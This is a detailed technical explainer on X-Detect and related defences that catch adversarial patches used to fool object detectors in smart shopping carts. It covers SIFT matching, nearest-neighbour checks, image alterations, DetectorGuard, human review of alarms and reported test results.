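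2. **Find extrema.** It subtracts neighbouring copies, $D(x, y, \sigma) = L(x, y, k\sigma) - L(x, y, \sigma)$, which makes spots of a particular size stand out. A pixel is a candidate if its value in $D$ is higher or lower than all 26 neighbours: eight around it, nine at the next finer blur and nine at the next coarser one.

3. **Discard weak candidates.** The program drops spots with low contrast, where $|D|$ is under 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also drops spots along a straight edge, which could slide along the edge from one picture to the next. In one small photograph, 832 candidates shrank to 729 and then to 536.

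4. **Assign an orientation.** Around each keypoint, the program measures the directions in which brightness changes and sorts them into 36 bins. The strongest direction becomes the keypoint's "up", and everything that follows is relative to it. An upside-down bottle therefore needs no prototype of its own if the camera still faces the same side.

5. **Describe the surroundings.** A square around the keypoint is divided into 4 × 4 regions. For each region, the program records how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions. This gives 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers, the descriptor.

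6. **Match.** For each keypoint in the new image, the program finds the stored descriptor at the smallest distance.

The descriptor changes little when the lighting changes. Adding the same amount of light to every pixel leaves the differences between pixels unchanged. Doubling the contrast doubles all 128 numbers, and the program cancels this by rescaling the list to length 1. It then caps each number at 0.2 and rescales again, so that one strong highlight cannot dominate the list.

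Every keypoint has a nearest neighbour, even if the object is not in the database at all. Lowe therefore compares the distance $d_1$ to the nearest descriptor with the distance $d_2$ to the next nearest, and keeps a match only if

$$\frac{d_1}{d_2} \le 0.8$$

Distances of 0.30 and 0.60 give a ratio of 0.5, so the program keeps the match. Distances of 0.30 and 0.32 give a ratio of 0.94, so the program discards the match because the spot resembles two things about equally. On a database of 40,000 keypoints, this test removed 90% of the false matches and less than 5% of the correct ones.

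Lowe takes the second descriptor in the ratio test from a different object than the first, which matters for groceries. A program that compares the cut-out with one prototype at a time cannot do this, because both descriptors come from the same picture. If two wines from one vineyard have the same crest, for example, the crest passes the test against each wine separately and adds to both counts. If the program pools the prototypes of all products, the crest is nearly equally distant from both wines and fails the test, leaving only the parts of the label that differ between the wines.

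### X-Detect's settings and its two rules

X-Detect uses OpenCV's default settings for SIFT, except that it keeps at most 1,000 keypoints per picture and uses four pyramid levels. These levels are probably layers within an octave, because OpenCV calculates the number of octaves from the picture's size and lets the user set only the number of layers in each, normally three. Lowe found that three layers gave the most repeatable keypoints, while more layers gave a larger number of less stable ones. OpenCV's default contrast filter is also more lenient than the one in Lowe's 2004 paper. OpenCV divides a threshold of 0.04 by the number of layers, which gives 0.01 for four layers, compared with 0.03 in the paper. Together these settings produce more keypoints on plain packaging and more chance matches everywhere.

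When a picture has more than 1,000 keypoints, the program keeps the 1,000 with the highest contrast. A typical image of 500 × 500 pixels has about 2,000 keypoints, so at that density a cut-out exceeds the limit when it is larger than roughly 125,000 pixels. Adversarial patches are often garish, so on a large cut-out, a patch's keypoints could replace those of the label beneath and around it.

In simplified notation, the formula that Hofman and colleagues give for the whole extraction check is

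$$\hat{c} = K\left(\max_i n_i\right)$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of keypoints that match between the extracted object and prototype $i$. The maximum runs over all the prototypes, and $K$ is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which turns the counts into a product name $\hat{c}$.

The formula is loose, since the maximum is a single number and a number alone doesn't identify a product. The accompanying text describes two different ways to get from counts to a name. In one passage, the classifier takes a majority vote among the $k$ closest prototypes, with $k = 7$ in the experiments. In another, it selects the class of the prototype with the most matching keypoints. With $c_i$ for the product that prototype $i$ shows and $N_7$ for the seven prototypes with the highest counts, the rules are

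$$\hat{c}_{\text{best}} = c_{i^*}, \quad i^* = \arg\max_i n_i \qquad\qquad \hat{c}_{\text{vote}} = \arg\max_c \left|\{i \in N_7 : c_i = c\}\right|$$

They can disagree. In this invented example, the cut-out is a bottle of wine.

| Rank | Product in the prototype | Matching keypoints |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | wine | 64 |
| 2 | wine | 41 |
| 3 | milk | 30 |
| 4 | milk | 27 |
| 5 | milk | 25 |
| 6 | milk | 24 |
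| 7 | wine | 22 |

The best match is wine by a wide margin, but the majority vote is milk, 4 to 3. If a thief has patched the bottle and the detector reports milk, the best-match rule detects the attack, while voting misses it because its result matches the detector's. If the bottle is clean and the detector correctly reports wine, voting causes a false alarm.

This can easily happen when the prototypes show a product from all sides. With ten views around a bottle, a bottle facing halfway between two of them is 18 degrees from each and 54 degrees from the next two. Only two wine prototypes will match well, and chance matches will fill most of the other five places. A smaller $k$ would help, since wine wins 2 to 1 with $k = 3$. Weighting each vote by its count would also help, giving wine 127 and milk 106.

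One advantage of the vote is that it may still give the right answer when a prototype is mislabeled. If someone has filed a picture of wine under milk, that single picture can make the best-match rule fail. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless use only the closest catalogue image for Walmart's much larger range. The stated value of seven for $k$ suggests that the X-Detect experiments used the vote, because the best-match rule doesn't use $k$.

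The choice could affect the main weakness of the extraction check, which is false alarms. In the white-box cart test, the check flagged 30% of clean videos. When the target detector identifies a clean product correctly, a false alarm means that the classifier named the wrong one. If the detector was nearly always right on those videos, the classifier was wrong about 30% of the time, with only 20 products to choose from. Possible causes include a vote that lets in poor matches, as well as bad cut-outs and the problems that follow.

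### Where counting matches goes wrong

Choosing the prototype with the most matching keypoints favours detailed labels, which have more keypoints that can match by accident. Suppose the extracted object is a plain milk carton. The correct prototype has 60 keypoints, of which 11 match, while an ornate wine label has 900, of which 13 match by accident. The carton is then classified as wine, although only 1.4% of the wine label's keypoints match, compared with 18% of the milk carton's. Dividing each count by the number of keypoints in the prototype corrects this, but it favours very plain prototypes, because one with four keypoints scores 25% after a single accidental match.

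A better remedy is to check whether the matches make geometric sense, which Lowe does and the X-Detect formula does not. If a label at position $(x, y)$ in the prototype reappears at $(u, v)$ in the cut-out, turned, resized or tilted, then approximately

$$\begin{pmatrix} u \\ v \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} m_1 & m_2 \\ m_3 & m_4 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x \\ y \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} t_x \\ t_y \end{pmatrix}$$

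with the same six numbers for every keypoint. Each match supplies two equations, so three matches fix all six numbers, and the program can then discard any match that doesn't fit. Thirteen accidental matches will rarely agree on one position, size and angle. Lowe also estimates how many false matches to expect, given the size of the object and the number of keypoints in that area, and accepts an object only if the probability of a correct identification exceeds 0.98. Three consistent matches may be enough for a small object. A large, heavily textured one may need ten.

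Plain packaging causes trouble for the opposite reason. A white carton with one line of text may have so few keypoints that no product gets three consistent matches. The classifier should then abstain, because the closest prototype is little better than a guess. But if the program raises no alarm when the classifier abstains, a thief can cover the whole label with a plain sticker and a small patch without triggering the alarm. The program needs some other response, such as asking the customer to scan the barcode.

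Even an ordinary patch can remove many of the useful keypoints. The 60 × 60 pixel patch in the earlier example covers 12.5% of the outlined bottle, but most of a wine bottle is smooth dark glass, and nearly all its keypoints lie on the label. If the label holds 200 of the bottle's 220 keypoints and the patch hides half the label, 120 remain. That is still plenty, because the patch doesn't change the descriptors of spots well away from it, which is the main attraction of local features. If the patch hides the entire label, only 20 remain. A second camera, which the experimental cart had, and prototypes of the back label reduce this danger, because the thief then has to cover both sides.

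Near-identical packaging is the hardest case because SIFT doesn't capture some important differences, such as colour and size. It works in greyscale, so a red and a green carton with the same design can produce almost the same features. It also compensates for size, so a one-litre bottle matches a two-litre bottle with the same label. Pooling the prototypes, as in the crest example, helps when some part of the design differs. Colour has to be compared separately, for instance by measuring the proportions of each colour in the two pictures. Measuring size requires a camera at a known distance, or two cameras that can measure the distance. Some retail systems also read the text on the package. If none of these methods separates two products, the store can treat them as one class for this check. It then can't catch a thief who passes off one as the other, but this matters little if their prices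 are close.

Blur removes fine detail, including the smallest keypoints. Larger keypoints survive better because SIFT searches at several levels of blur. In a test of X-Detect on increasingly obscured scenes, the extraction check raised more alarms on both attacked and clean scenes as usable keypoints disappeared. A cart records video, so the simplest remedy is to classify the sharpest frame, or to classify several frames and require the results to match. Adding blurred copies of the prototypes may also help.

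### Deep k-Nearest Neighbours

*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) describes an older method that offers a principled way to decide how many matches are too few. It uses stored examples to judge whether a neural network's answer can be trusted. A network processes an image in layers, and each layer turns the previous layer's output into a new list of numbers. For every layer, the method finds the 75 training images whose numbers are most similar to those of the new image. If the network's answer is "stop sign" but most of the neighbours in the early layers are speed limit signs, something is wrong.

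To turn this into a score, the method counts the neighbours that disagree with a candidate label $j$, over all layers:

$$\alpha(x, j) = \sum_{\lambda} \left|\{i \in \Omega_\lambda : i \ne j\}\right|$$

where $\Omega_\lambda$ is the collection of neighbours' labels at layer $\lambda$. It then compares the count with counts for clean images that played no part in training. Suppose 45 of 225 neighbours disagree with "stop sign", and only 30 of 750 clean images had as much disagreement with their true labels. The support for "stop sign" is 30/750 = 0.04. The method chooses the label with the highest support and reports that support as the answer's credibility.

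The same calibration would work for keypoints. A store could run 750 clean cut-outs through the matching program and record how many matches each has with its own product. If only 15 have eight matches or fewer, a cut-out with eight matches with its closest product is in the lowest 2% of clean cases, which is a measured basis for abstaining. Calibrating each product separately would allow a lower minimum for a plain carton than for an ornate bottle.

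Papernot and McDaniel found that the neighbour method hardly affected accuracy on clean images. On traffic signs, accuracy rose from 93.4% to 93.6%. On attacked images, the benefit varied greatly. After the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a very small change to the image that causes an error, the network alone classified 3.0% of the signs correctly and the neighbour method 74.5%. After the Basic Iterative Method, which takes many small steps towards a wrong answer, the figures were 6.5% and 13.6%. Most of the remaining errors had low credibility, so rejecting low-credibility answers would have caught many of them.

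These attacks made slight changes to whole images and did not use patches. The neighbours also came from the attacked network's own layers, so a pattern that alters those layers' outputs can alter the neighbours too. X-Detect instead compares pictures with a method that shares nothing with the detector.

The 2018 paper is also an early example of using the nearest training images to suggest what misled a network. A well-known network had labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football "basketball". The ten nearest training images in that class showed basketball players, often with the ball in the air near the top of the picture. When Papernot and McDaniel cropped the ball out, the label changed to "racket", and the nearest images showed tennis players on grass who, like Obama, were dressed in white.

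### Learned embeddings

Most recent product recognition systems use embeddings instead of hand-designed descriptors. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for a whole picture, so that similar pictures get similar lists. Classification still works by nearest neighbour, and adding a new product still requires only pictures of it. Well-known embedding networks include CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with text, and Meta's DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learned from pictures alone.

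Zhang and colleagues tested such networks on 5,043 pictures of products on Walmart's shelves. For each picture, the program had to find the right product among 2,155 by comparing the picture with catalogue images.

| Network | Right product first | Right product in the first five |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 35.53% | 61.39% |
| DINOv3 | 53.83% | 78.12% |
| Gemini-Embedding-2 (Google) | 68.71% | 89.34% |
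| DINOv3 after training on products | 80.73% | 94.70% |

General-purpose networks, then, are not good enough by themselves. They learn what makes a bottle look like a bottle, and a shop needs to know which bottle. The training used triplets: a shelf picture $q$, a catalogue picture $p$ of the same product and a catalogue picture $n$ of another. With $e$ for the embedding, the network tries to reduce

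$$\max\left(0,\; \|e(q) - e(p)\|^2 - \|e(q) - e(n)\|^2 + \alpha\right)$$

This reaches zero once the wrong product is farther away than the right one by at least the margin $\alpha$. The network learns little from a randomly chosen $n$, because most products look nothing alike. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose $n$ from the 50 products most similar to the right one. Without that step, accuracy fell from 80.73% to 74.81%. They also paired images taken from the same viewpoint, such as two side views, so that the network would learn to distinguish products rather than viewpoints.

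The training carried over to new products. When Zhang and colleagues removed every test product from the training data, accuracy fell only to 80.23%. When they trained on just six of the 52 product categories, accuracy was still 75.77%. So a store could use a network that someone else had trained and add products by adding pictures of them, as with SIFT.

The experiment did not include SIFT, so it doesn't directly show how much accuracy X-Detect would gain from embeddings. Still, a 19% error rate among 2,155 products compares well with roughly 30% among 20, especially since the products in the shelf pictures were often blurred, rotated or partly hidden. But 19% would be far too high for an alarm. If the target detector were perfect and every disagreement set off the alarm, nearly one in five clean products would trigger it.

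Embeddings also provide a less independent check on the target detector, since the embedding network and the detector are both neural networks trained on photographs. A patch can change the embedding of the entire picture, but it changes only the SIFT descriptors computed from areas it overlaps. Zhang and colleagues did not test patched products, so the size of this risk is unknown.

#### Getting the visible reasons back

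An embedding gives staff a similarity score, such as 0.83. They can look at the nearest stored picture, but they can't see which part of it produced the score. SIFT, by contrast, shows them which spots match.

Wickstrøm, Kampffmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Keypoint Counting Classifiers*, tried to combine learned features with matches that people can count. Their method is structured much like X-Detect's. It removes the background with Segment Anything and a companion model that locates objects. It then divides the object into 8 or 12 pieces and describes each piece by the average of its DINOv2 features. Two pieces match only if each is the other's nearest neighbour. Each class has ten prototypes, and its score is its share of all matches.

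On photographs of 200 bird species, this method was right 82.2% of the time, against 85.0% for a classifier that compared whole pictures using the same DINOv2 features. The figures were 90.0% and 94.0% for cat and dog breeds, and 44.8% and 59.4% for car models. Giving visible reasons therefore lowered accuracy by three or four percentage points on birds and pets, and by nearly 15 on cars. Methods trained on the car pictures scored between 86.1% and 93.6%. The car result is probably the best guide to groceries, because car models differ in small details, as do two flavours of the same yoghurt.

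The visible reasons also may not help people much. Wickstrøm and colleagues showed 51 people the matched keypoints and asked whether the classifier was right. When it was right, 88% of the answers were correct, but when it was wrong, only 35% were, which is worse than chance. The participants rated the matches as good even when the classifier was wrong, probably because the matches often were good, as when two birds of different species have similar beaks.

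In a shop, this would lead employees to confidently accuse customers because of false alarms. An employee who sees twenty neat lines between a customer's bottle and a picture of a more expensive wine may well believe that the two match. Employees have an advantage over the participants, who knew a fair amount about AI and very little about birds, because someone who stocks the shelves knows the products and can pick up the bottle. Showing the best match for the detector's label beside the best match for the classifier's would help, because the employee would then compare two candidates instead of approving one.

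A store could also use an embedding to pick the five most likely products, then use SIFT with a geometric check to choose among them and supply the lines. On the Walmart pictures, this could be right at most 94.7% of the time, because the five included the right product only that often.

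## Deciding when to raise an alarm

X-Detect's alarm rule fits on one line. Let $O_c$ be the class that the target detector reports for the main object in the scene, and $\hat{c}$ the class that the check arrives at. The alarm goes off when

$$\hat{c} \ne O_c$$

The rule doesn't check for a patch, so it can't distinguish a successful attack from an ordinary mistake. A bottle of wine can produce these four cases, among others.

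| Scene | Detector reports | Check reports | Alarm | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | wine | wine | no | both are right |
| Patched | milk | wine | yes | the patch fooled the detector |
| Clean | port | wine | yes | the detector made an ordinary mistake |
| Clean | wine | vinegar | yes | the check made a mistake |

An alarm is still of some use when the detector mistakes wine for port, because the customer was about to pay the wrong price, but it only causes trouble when the check mistakes wine for vinegar, because the price was right.

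On clean scenes where the detector reports the true product $y$, the false positive rate is the check's own error rate:

$$\text{FPR} = \Pr(\hat{c} \ne y)$$

Catching attacks is easier. If the patch has made the detector report the class $t$, the alarm stays silent only when the check reports $t$ as well:

$$\text{TPR} = 1 - \Pr(\hat{c} = t)$$

A high true positive rate is weak evidence that a check can recognise objects. If a patch makes the detector label wine as milk, the check catches the attack by giving any label other than milk, even a wrong one. A program that named one of 20 products at random would therefore catch 95% of successful attacks, but it would also flag 95% of clean scenes.

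The detector's own mistakes also cause false alarms. If the detector is wrong on 2% of clean scenes, the check is wrong on 5%, and their mistakes are independent, then exactly one of the two is wrong on $0.02 \times 0.95 + 0.98 \times 0.05 = 6.8\%$ of clean scenes, and each of those scenes triggers an alarm.

An attack goes undetected when the patch pushes both methods to the same wrong answer, which is more likely if they have parts in common. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) tested a patch designed to make an image classifier, ResNet-50, answer "toaster". The patch cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.13% to 55.04%. A nearest-neighbour method that compared images by the same network's internal features reached 59.30% on the patched images, so looking up stored examples recovered only a small part of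 the loss. SIFT shares no features with the detector, so a patch should be less likely to fool both in the same way.

X-Detect's rule treats all disagreements alike, but a thief gains only if the detector's product is cheaper than the real one. A store could ignore disagreements in which the check's product costs no more than the detector's. The wine-and-vinegar mistake would then raise no alarm. If the check confuses products equally often in both directions, this change would remove roughly half of the false alarms it causes. However, the store would miss a few thefts, when the check mistakes the patched wine for something even cheaper than milk.

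### Running the detector again on altered scenes

The scene-processing check runs the target detector again on several altered copies of the whole scene and combines the answers. It needs only the detector's output, with no access to its weights, and it needs no prototypes. Hofman and colleagues used five alterations:

- blur, at a strength of 6 for patches added digitally to photographs and 12 for the shopping cart
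- sharpening
- random noise, at 0.35 in the cart
- darkening, at 0.1
- style transfer, a technique that applies the colours and textures of one picture to the content of another. Here the scene serves as both pictures, so the copy differs only slightly from the original.

If $P_m(c)$ is the probability that the detector gives to class $c$ for the main object in copy $m$, the check reports the class with the highest total:

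$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_c \sum_m P_m(c)$$

Adding up the probabilities for each label can give a different result from counting how many copies report it. Suppose three copies report wine with probabilities of 0.62, 0.58 and 0.55, and two report milk with 0.95 and 0.90. If the remaining probability is spread thinly over other products, milk has the higher total, about 1.85 to 1.75, even though most copies report wine. Summing therefore favors a patch that makes the detector very confident.

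Hofman and colleagues chose their alterations by testing them on clean scenes. A store could do the same with clean pictures that its detector already gets right, raising the strength of each alteration step by step and counting how many labels change. An alteration that changes a few labels can still be worth keeping, because the other altered copies can outweigh it. The blur settings differed between photographs and the cart, which suggests that the strengths need tuning for every installation.

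An alteration can leave clean scenes intact and still fail to disrupt the patch. For one of their two attack methods, Hofman and colleagues trained the patches under random rotations and with brightness multiplied by factors from 0.8 to 1.6. They don't explain the darkening value of 0.1. It could mean removing a tenth of the light, which gives a brightness factor of 0.9 that the patches were trained to withstand, or leaving only a tenth, which is far outside the training range. Blur, noise and style transfer were not part of that training, so they probably disrupt these patches more.

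This check seldom catches the detector's ordinary mistakes because it runs the same detector again on an altered image. If the detector mistakes wine for port in the original image, it will probably make the same mistake in a slightly blurred one, and the check will raise no alarm. For the same reason, a correct label usually stays the same after the alterations, so the check should cause fewer false alarms than keypoint matching. But because the check measures how stable the detector's answer is, it misses a patch that still produces the same wrong label after the alterations.

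### One bottle, four configurations

A store can use either check alone or combine them, and Hofman and colleagues tested two ways of combining them. The summed-probability rule adds the two checks' probabilities for each product and compares the product with the highest total to the detector's label. They call this "majority voting", though it doesn't count votes. The two-stage rule runs the scene-processing check first and passes the scene to the extraction check only if the first check's label differs from the detector's.

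Take a patched bottle of wine that the detector reports as milk. The probabilities below are invented.

| Altered copy | Wine | Milk |
|---|---|---|
| blurred | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| sharpened | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| noisy | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| darkened | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| style transfer | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.54 |

The patch is still effective enough that the scene-processing check returns milk. In the extraction check, five of the seven nearest prototypes show wine, one shows milk and one shows juice. Treating these shares as probabilities gives 0.71 for wine and 0.14 for milk.

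- **Extraction check alone:** it reports wine, the detector reports milk, and the alarm goes off.
- **Scene-processing check alone:** it reports milk, so there is no alarm.
- **Summed-probability rule:** wine gets 0.36 + 0.71 = 1.07 and milk gets 0.54 + 0.14 = 0.68. Wine wins and the alarm goes off.
- **Two-stage rule:** the scene-processing check agrees with the detector, so the program stops there without an alarm.

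The description of X-Detect doesn't say whether the program averages the five copies before adding them to the extraction check's shares, and the summed result depends on this. The calculation above averages them first, which gives each check equal weight. If the program instead adds all five copies, milk gets the higher total, 2.84 to 2.51, and the theft succeeds.

Combining the checks can prevent a false alarm on a clean bottle. Suppose the detector correctly reports wine and the altered copies agree, with an average probability of 0.90 for wine and 0.05 for vinegar. The extraction check wrongly classifies the bottle as vinegar, with four prototypes of vinegar and three of wine, so it would raise a false alarm if used alone. Under the summed-probability rule, wine wins by 1.33 to 0.62, and under the two-stage rule the extraction check never runs.

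The two-stage rule raises an alarm only if both checks disagree with the detector. It can't flag a larger share of clean scenes, or catch a larger share of attacks, than either check does alone. Suppose the checks catch 95% and 80% of attacks and flag 10% and 5% of clean scenes. If their errors are independent, the two-stage rule catches 76% of attacks and flags 0.5% of clean scenes. The errors are probably not independent, since a badly lit bottle is hard for both checks, and in the worst case the rule would flag 5% of clean scenes.

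Hofman and colleagues report a result slightly above this limit. In one cart test, the two-stage rule caught 76% of attacks, while its first stage alone caught 74%. The random noise may have differed between runs, or the program may not have worked quite as described.

The summed-probability rule has no such limit, because it accounts for each check's confidence. It can raise no alarm even when both checks disagree with the detector. Suppose the detector's label is milk, the extraction check gives wine 0.45 and milk 0.40, and the scene-processing check gives juice 0.45 and milk 0.40. Milk then has the highest sum, 0.80, so the rule raises no alarm. This seems to have happened in a test with adaptive attacks, where the extraction check detected every attack and the scene-processing check detected 96%, but the summed-probability rule detected only 92%.

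| Configuration | Missed attacks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction check alone | fewest | most |
| Scene-processing check alone | more | fewer |
| Summed-probability rule | usually between the two checks | few, if the check that is right is also confident |
| Two-stage rule | at least as many as the worse check | at most as many as the better check |

Hofman and colleagues recommend the two-stage rule for a company that cares most about its customers' experience, and either the extraction check alone or the summed-probability rule for one that puts revenue first. A store could also modify the summed-probability rule to raise an alarm only when the winning product beats the detector's product by a minimum margin. In the example, the patched wine leads by 0.39, so a margin of 0.3 would keep that alarm and remove those with smaller leads.

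### DetectorGuard

An earlier defence, DetectorGuard, also raises an alarm when two models disagree. Xiang and Mittal built it against hiding attacks, so it compares where the models detect objects and ignores how they classify them.

1. An ordinary detector draws its boxes.
2. A second network examines the image through small windows of 33 × 33 pixels, moving 8 pixels at a time. A patch can affect only the windows that it touches. For a patch $p$ pixels wide, windows $r$ wide and steps of $s$, the number affected in each direction is at most $\lceil (p + r - 1)/s \rceil$. A 32-pixel patch affects 8, and therefore at most 64 of the 2,304 positions in a 416 × 416 image.
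3. A classifier judges overlapping blocks of these positions. At each position, the program keeps only the highest score for any class other than background, then turns it into a 1 or a 0. The result is a map of where there is something.
4. The program erases the parts of the map that lie inside the detector's boxes. If a large cluster of 1s remains, the detector has probably missed an object, and the alarm goes off.

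DetectorGuard also replaces negative scores with zero, so a patch can at most erase the evidence at the positions it affects. This allowed Xiang and Mittal to prove that some objects were protected. For each object, they erased the affected positions for every possible patch location. If a large enough cluster always remained, no patch of that size could hide the object without raising an alarm. With the detector YOLOv4 on PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of everyday photographs, the proof covered 24.6% of objects when the patch was far from the object, but only 7.5% when it was on the object, which is where shoplifters put patches.

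The program raises an alarm only when the map shows something where the detector has no box. If the detector has a box where the map is empty, the program accepts the box, because the second network often misses real objects. In the same test, with the detector set to find 80% of the objects, this rule kept false alarms to 4.0% of clean images. X-Detect compares two labels, so it can't safely ignore one kind of mismatch in this way unless it also considers prices.

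DetectorGuard's second model is a classifier applied to small windows across the image, not an instance segmentation model as Hofman and colleagues write. They also write that the defence assumes a patch can't mislead both models at once, but Xiang and Mittal don't need this assumption for the objects that the proof covers.

Hofman and colleagues are right, however, that DetectorGuard doesn't protect against relabelling. When a patch makes the detector label wine as milk, the box stays where it was. The map correctly shows an object in the box, so DetectorGuard passes on the label "milk". It also misses attacks that make the detector report an object that isn't there, because it doesn't raise an alarm for a box over an empty part of the map.

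Xiang and Mittal deliberately discarded the labels because their robust classifier confused similar classes, such as bicycles and motorbikes, and each confusion could have caused a false alarm. The extraction check keeps the labels because the attack changes only them, and its false alarms largely result from that choice. Xiang and Mittal outlined an extension that would bring the labels back by classifying the contents of each box again, but they didn't test it. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) presents the same group's next defence, which relies on masking parts of the image and also targets hiding attacks.

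### What a reviewer sees

When X-Detect raises an alarm, it can show an employee three kinds of evidence. The first two come from the extraction check. One is a picture of the product beside its most similar prototype, with lines joining the matched keypoints, and the other is the set of other nearest prototypes used in the vote. The third comes from the scene-processing check and consists of the altered scenes, each with the detector's label. For the patched wine, the label might change from milk to wine when the scene is blurred.

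The lines help the employee judge whether the check recognised the right product, and the altered scenes show that the detector's output is unstable. A patch can cause this instability, but so can glare or a torn label, and neither display marks the patch.

An employee who can see into the cart may not need any of this to check whether the detector's label is right. If the cart recorded wine and contains wine, the alarm is false. If it recorded milk but contains wine, the employee needs to correct the price whatever the cause. Whether the customer cheated matters only in this second case, and a strange sticker on the bottle is better evidence of cheating than matched keypoints.

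No study appears to have tested whether X-Detect's explanations help shop staff make the right decision. The closest experiment, by Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, had 709 online participants with no special training. Each saw a picture with a classifier's label and confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Some also saw the most similar stored pictures, with or without marks on the matching regions.

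When labelling bird species, people rejected 53% of wrong labels if they saw regions marked by one of the two matching methods, 41% if they saw no explanation, and 33% if they saw unmarked pictures from a standard nearest-neighbour classifier. Similar pictures alone may have made wrong labels more believable. But people who saw the marks also accepted fewer correct labels, 86% compared with 90% without an explanation.

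Explanations seemed to make people less accurate on everyday objects. People without explanations were right 81.6% of the time, and the groups with them were right between 75.8% and 78.9% of the time. The groups judged different classifiers' answers on different pictures, which may account for part of the gap. Groceries resemble both everyday objects and birds, since staff know most products well but may struggle to tell two vintages of the same wine apart. The bird result is more encouraging than that of Wickstrøm and colleagues, but even at 53%, people accepted nearly half of the errors.

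Two experiments tested people on images that fool classifiers, though neither used patches. In *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, Folke, Li and colleagues (2021) asked 160 people to predict which of two labels a classifier would give to a photograph. Some were unaltered photographs that classifiers confidently mislabel. Example pictures helped people predict those errors, and saliency maps, which highlight the areas that most influenced the classifier, helped about four times as much. Both made predictions worse when the classifier was right. *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) tested online workers on images altered by a standard attack. The workers were less likely to go along with the classifier's mistakes when they were shown only the parts of the image behind its answer.

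X-Detect doesn't produce saliency maps, but Folke and colleagues' result suggests that it would be worth adding one for the target detector. If the map highlighted a sticker instead of the bottle's label, the employee would know where to look. *A Unified, Resilient, and Explainable Adversarial Patch Detector* describes AdvPatchXAI, a newer patch detector that points to the parts of an image that resemble learned examples.

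*Overcoming Adversarial Attacks for Human-in-the-Loop Applications* (2023) lists as open questions which explanations people find useful and whether more robust explanations improve their decisions. A shop could test this directly by giving employees a mix of real and false alarms, with and without explanations, and counting the thefts they let pass and the honest customers they accuse. If most alarms at work will be false, most alarms in the test should be too, because people who expect half of alarms to be thefts may judge the same picture differently.

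## Results on a smart shopping cart and on standard image sets

Hofman and colleagues tested X-Detect on real products with printed patches in a shopping cart, and on everyday photographs with patches added by computer. The cart test is larger and much closer to the wine-and-milk fraud.

### Twenty products and 17 patches

The cart carried two identical webcams and a personal computer, which sent the video to a server running the target detector. Hofman and colleagues used these cameras to take the 2,200 pictures in the Superstore set, which are spread evenly over the 20 products. The set has 1,600 pictures for training and 600 for testing.

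They then computed 17 patches with two published methods, DPatch and one by Lee and Kolter, using test pictures of the cheap products. They printed the patches in sizes from 200 × 200 to 400 × 400 pixels and used the smallest size that fooled the detector on an expensive product. They recorded 1,700 videos of a patched product going into the cart and 1,700 clean videos.

Choosing the smallest patch that works probably helps the defence a little. A patch barely big enough to fool the detector is more likely to fail once the scene-processing check blurs the picture, and a thief could print a bigger one.

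Only successful attacks count, which leaves about 1,360 of the 1,700 attack videos for the white-box attacker and about 476 for the model-agnostic one.

### What the alarms caught

Each cell gives the true positive rate, then the false positive rate. Ad-YOLO and SAC are older defences that learn what patches look like.

| Attacker | Extraction check | Scene-processing check | Summed-probability rule | Two-stage rule | Ad-YOLO | SAC |
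|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 98% / 30% | 89% / 7% | 92% / 0% | 88% / 0% | 13% / 0% | 40% / 32% |
| Gray-box | 98% / 30% | 78% / 7% | 88% / 0% | 78% / 0% | 11% / 0% | 37% / 38% |
| Model-specific | 94% / 30% | 74% / 7% | 85% / 0% | 76% / 0% | 13% / 0% | 39% / 32% |
| Model-agnostic | 95% / 31% | 77% / 7% | 85% / 4% | 75% / 2% | 10% / 10% | 45% / 42% |

The extraction check catches nearly all the patches, but it raises too many false alarms for a shop to use. The summed-probability rule looks best overall. Its detection rate is six to ten percentage points lower than the extraction check's, but it eliminates nearly all the false alarms. It also has the highest accuracy in all four rows (96% against 94% for the two-stage rule in the white-box case), although the paper's text describes the two-stage rule as the most accurate.

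The 0% false positive rate highlighted in the abstract holds for the two combined rules in the first three rows. In the last row, where the target detectors are Cascade R-CNN, Cascade RPN and YOLOv3, their rates are 4% and 2%.

The scene-processing check does worse against attackers who know less. Hofman and colleagues attribute this to selection. A patch that fools a detector it was never computed against is unusually robust, and the weaker patches that fail to do so aren't counted. The true positive rates in different rows therefore describe different sets of patches, and comparing them can be misleading.

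A store would rather know what share of attempted thefts succeed. A theft succeeds when the patch fools the detector and the alarm misses it, so this share is the attack's success rate multiplied by the share of successful attacks that the alarm misses. For the white-box attacker and the two-stage rule, it is 80% × 12% = 9.6%.

| Attacker | No defence | Extraction check | Scene-processing check | Summed-probability rule | Two-stage rule |
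|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 80% | 1.6% | 8.8% | 6.4% | 9.6% |
| Gray-box | 74% | 1.5% | 16.3% | 8.9% | 16.3% |
| Model-specific | 33% | 2.0% | 8.6% | 5.0% | 7.9% |
| Model-agnostic | 28% | 1.4% | 6.4% | 4.2% | 7.0% |

These figures are approximate because the last three rows multiply averages over several detectors. By these figures, though, the gray-box attacker did better than the white-box one against three of the four configurations. The gray-box patches fooled the detector slightly less often, but those that did were harder to catch.

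The scene-processing check flags 7% of clean videos in every row, which is hard to explain because it runs a different detector or group of detectors each time. The averages may agree by coincidence. On photographs, with another detector, the figure was far from 7%.

### Ad-YOLO and SAC

Both comparison systems needed adapting, and how Hofman and colleagues adapted them affects how much the comparison is worth.

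*Adversarial YOLO* (2021) introduced Ad-YOLO to protect detectors that look for people. It adds an "adversarial patch" class, so that the detector reports patches the way it reports people. In the original tests, YOLOv2's average precision on people fell to 33.93% under patch attacks, while Ad-YOLO's was 80.31%. For the cart, Hofman and colleagues made extra patches, photographed them or pasted them onto products, drew boxes around them by hand and retrained the target detectors with the additional class. The defence raises an alarm when the detector reports a patch.

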